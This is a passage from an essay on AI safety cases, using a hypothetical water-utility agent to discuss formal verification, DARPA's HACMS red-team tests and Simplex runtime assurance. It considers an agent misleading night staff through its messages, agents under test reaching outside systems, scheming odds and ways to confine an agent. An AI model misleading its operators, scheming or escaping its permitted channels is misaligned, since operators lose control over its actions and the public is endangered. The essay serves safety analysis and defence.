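The agent's certificates cover its updates but not its messages to staff. Suppose it sends 10,000 messages a year and one in a million leads somebody to do serious harm. The chance of serious harm in a year is then about 1 per cent, five times the risk from the doubtful assumptions, and nothing the utility proves about updates will change it. An agent may also find channels that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems in July.

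The best evidence that engineers can close the software channels comes from DARPA's HACMS project, which had attackers try to break into partly verified vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) comes partly from DARPA itself, but the tests it describes were demanding. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They took control of a small quadcopter in mid-flight by sending it a command to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

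Researchers then rebuilt much of the drone's software. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks, again with all the code and documents, and could not break in.

The next test was closer to the utility's situation because the attackers started inside, with full administrative control of one part of the drone's computer. That part ran unverified camera software, and the verified seL4 kernel separated it from the rest. While the drone was flying, the attackers destroyed the camera software but could not get out of their part of the computer or affect the flight. A Boeing helicopter with the same kind of separation also withstood them.

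These failures count as evidence because the same team had broken into every vehicle at the start, and because the proofs gave a separate reason to expect the attacks to fail. HACMS is therefore strong evidence that the claims can be true and that software can confine a hostile program. However, the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access, and it addressed only security problems caused by errors in code. The vehicles' makers also knew which movements were dangerous, and the attackers did not try to persuade anyone to do anything.

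Its final phase does suggest one way to deal with staff whom an agent has misled. The researchers gave the helicopter a verified geofence, a program that overrides any command to fly outside a permitted area. In a demonstration, malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker could not make the helicopter leave that area. The geofence limits the effects of anyone's mistakes or malice, whatever caused them.

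*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after major surgery. Large amounts of morphine can be lethal, and nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The utility could treat its night operator the same way by fitting the inlet valve with a device that has its own sealed sensor and keeps the valve closed when the tank is nearly full. The operator then could not flood the town with that valve, even if a message persuaded it to try.

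However, the sealed sensor might also fail, and the operator would then need to override the device. Hobbs and colleagues list the ability to switch off an automatic safety system among the things its designers must consider. An agent that can persuade the operator to use the override regains its channel. If the utility requires a second person at another site to agree, the agent has to mislead two people, which is harder, but the utility has no certificate that the agent can't do it.

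Besides controlling the valve, staff set the chlorine dose, pay suppliers and tell the fire brigade how much water there is. Each of these needs its own limit before the messages stop mattering for safety. The utility could instead let the agent choose only from 20 fixed sentences, such as "inspect pump 3", after checking that the normal response to each is safe in every situation the agent could create. That would close most of the channel, but the agent could no longer report any problem that the people who wrote the sentences had not thought of.

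### What happens when the utility says no

Refusing whatever lacks a certificate helps only if there is an acceptable fallback. One general solution is the computer scientist Lui Sha's *Simplex architecture*, which lets a simple, verified controller take over from a complex one that nobody can verify.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose the utility has a million customer records, a fast sorting program that is unverified, and a slow one that has been proved correct. It runs the fast program behind a verified layer that lets it reorder the records but not change, add or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass and about a million comparisons. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the records instead. The final answer is always right, no matter how the first sort was done, even if a person did it by hand.

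Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the system accepts a command unless it might leave the machine in a state that the simple controller could not keep stable. A gatekeeper that requires a proof before each of the agent's actions applies the same rule. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller is new and complex. Its backup uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years, and the aircraft is meant to stay within the conditions in which the backup can keep it stable.

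Engineers call the general approach *runtime assurance*, and it has saved at least one life. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot, the unverified controller in this case, passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

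Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when the main controller changes. This suits a weaker assessor, because the utility could replace its agent with a far more capable one and keep the proof about the backup. The utility could not keep its conclusions about channels as easily, because the new agent might find channels that the old one missed. Hobbs and colleagues also describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

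Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part or the software that links them, the simple part must run in time, and it must keep working despite every fault the design allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. If the backup or the switch that activates it does not run correctly, for instance because the computer they share has crashed, the guarantee no longer holds. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. The checks themselves must still be correct. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions between F-16s even though the networks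 sometimes issue unsafe commands.

The backup must also take over while it can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not broken a rule yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A tank holding 95 cubic metres with its valve open is in the same position, because another 10 can enter while the valve closes.

Some machines have no safe way to stop. An aeroplane that stops flying falls, so its backup might fly it in a safe circle. The tank also has no valve position that is safe to hold, since even a closed valve eventually leaves the town dry. Its backup therefore has to be a working controller that opens the valve at 63 and closes it at 87. The premise that withholding is safe then becomes a claim that this controller is safe, which an engineer can check because the controller is two lines long.

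The premise is much weaker for updates and messages. If the current controller has a fault and the agent can't prove its repair correct, the utility keeps the fault. If none of the 20 fixed sentences can express the agent's warning about an overheating pump, the pump burns out. A temperature alarm can serve as a fallback for that warning, roughly as the simple controller does for the valve, but only for failures that somebody foresaw.

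In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. The foundation model would not control the machine directly, and engineers would prove properties of the interfaces and simpler components around it. The paper is a research agenda, and one of the challenges it lists is how to combine evidence from testing, verification and monitoring. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore do not regard the step from separate claims to a safe system as solved for systems of this kind.

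### Choosing the claims

Feakins and colleagues describe a process in which safety engineers first establish what the system is and where it will operate, then list what could cause harm, and only then ask what evidence would show that each risk is acceptable. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to say.

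Claiming only what a weaker assessor can verify carries the same danger. Suppose one utility starts with its verification tools and proves 50 theorems, such as that every update finishes within a second, never reads memory it shouldn't, and never divides by zero. Another starts with the table of four hazards, addresses three of them, and leaves a blank beside the misleading message. The second file is more useful to an assessor, though it looks less impressive, because it shows which hazard remains unaddressed.

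People who want to deploy a system have a reason to produce the first file. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt fears that writing a safety case has researchers arguing that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. Ord and colleagues note a similar bias among risk modelers, who tend to reach the answer they want. A checker does not protect against this bias, because every theorem in such a file can be true.

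Whether a claim can be verified still matters once the utility has its list of hazards. It can then look for a design in which a checkable claim rules out each hazard, as with the padlock and the valve's sealed sensor. HACMS worked this way. Its researchers advise against trying to verify existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. They also advise against verifying everything. They concentrated on the parts that protect the rest, which is why a small, verified kernel could contain a large, unverified camera program.

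Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose neural networks, since people have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for more modest software. HACMS is a reasonable answer to the worry about modest software. The doubt about large networks is well founded, and it is a reason to build verified components around a network instead of trying to prove theorems about its internals.

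A developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, and finally a named person accepts whatever risk remains and records that decision. This order suits the agent's messages. The utility could eliminate the hazard by cutting off the messages, or reduce it by restricting the agent to fixed sentences and limiting what staff can do. If it does neither, somebody at the utility has to sign a document saying that the messages carry a risk that no certificate addresses.

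In Britain, a remaining risk is acceptable if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This works for a flood, whose damage people can estimate. Feakins and colleagues note that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they propose using the same test to deal with this problem. But the test works only if somebody first puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

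### What restriction costs, and who would pay

For machines, the loss of usefulness can be small. A test pilot noticed no difference in how the Boeing helicopter handled with the new software. On a standard speed test, the seL4 kernel took 227 processor cycles, about 10 per cent more than the 206 taken by an unverified competitor. The first rebuilt drone could do only about 80 per cent of the original's satellite navigation. The agent controlling the tank must keep the reading between 63 and 87, which leaves it 24 of the tank's 100 cubic metres to work with when it buys cheap electricity. The utility gives up some savings but keeps most of the benefit of an automatic controller.

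A general-purpose assistant would lose far more of its usefulness, because most of what people want from it, such as advice, letters and programs for jobs that nobody has specified, has no certificate. A company that withheld all of this would have little left to sell, but releasing it means dropping the sixth premise.

Greenblatt doubts that companies will accept burdens of this kind. He gives frontier developers a less than 20 per cent chance of producing high-assurance safety cases for the first AI system able to replace virtually everyone who does intellectual work, if they build it within four years. By high assurance he means something like showing that a company's lifetime risk of causing an existential catastrophe is under 0.25 per cent. The company would have to protect its model from the most capable state hackers and rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable,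 he thinks he might still put the chance of scheming at around 3 per cent, 12 times the 0.25 per cent limit. A 2 per cent chance that the safety case's assumptions are wrong, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they are, would add 0.2 per cent of risk, four fifths of the limit.

He also expects that no company would stop on its own for lack of such a case, because a pause of several years would leave it unable to compete. He believes that a company more careful than its rivals often shouldn't stop, since it could use its own systems to reduce the risk that others create.

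Restricted claims partly address Greenblatt's worry about scheming. A limit on what an agent can reach doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so a 3 per cent chance of scheming is easier to accept in an agent that can only move a valve between two safe levels. But they make his worry about competition worse, because the strategy works only if the company withholds things that its customers would pay for. His estimate is also one person's judgement about the hardest version of the task, a case that covers everything a company does. Certifying one agent for one job is closer to what HACMS researchers did when they spent 16 months rebuilding a drone to withstand expert attackers. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the four-category scheme for AI safety cases, is more hopeful than Greenblatt. He thinks developers could become more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system is safe if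 they had a couple of years for careful research, but he doesn't expect them to provide high assurance against extinction-level risks for at least five years.

Other industries pay for assurance largely because they have to. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation demands strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion. Fisher and colleagues expect that in some sectors full proofs will always be too expensive unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them. Greenblatt thinks governments are unlikely to impose such a requirement on AI companies in time if progress is fast. Without that requirement, a company has a strong incentive to certify only what is cheap to certify, such as the code that reaches the valve, and to let the agent keep writing to the night operator.
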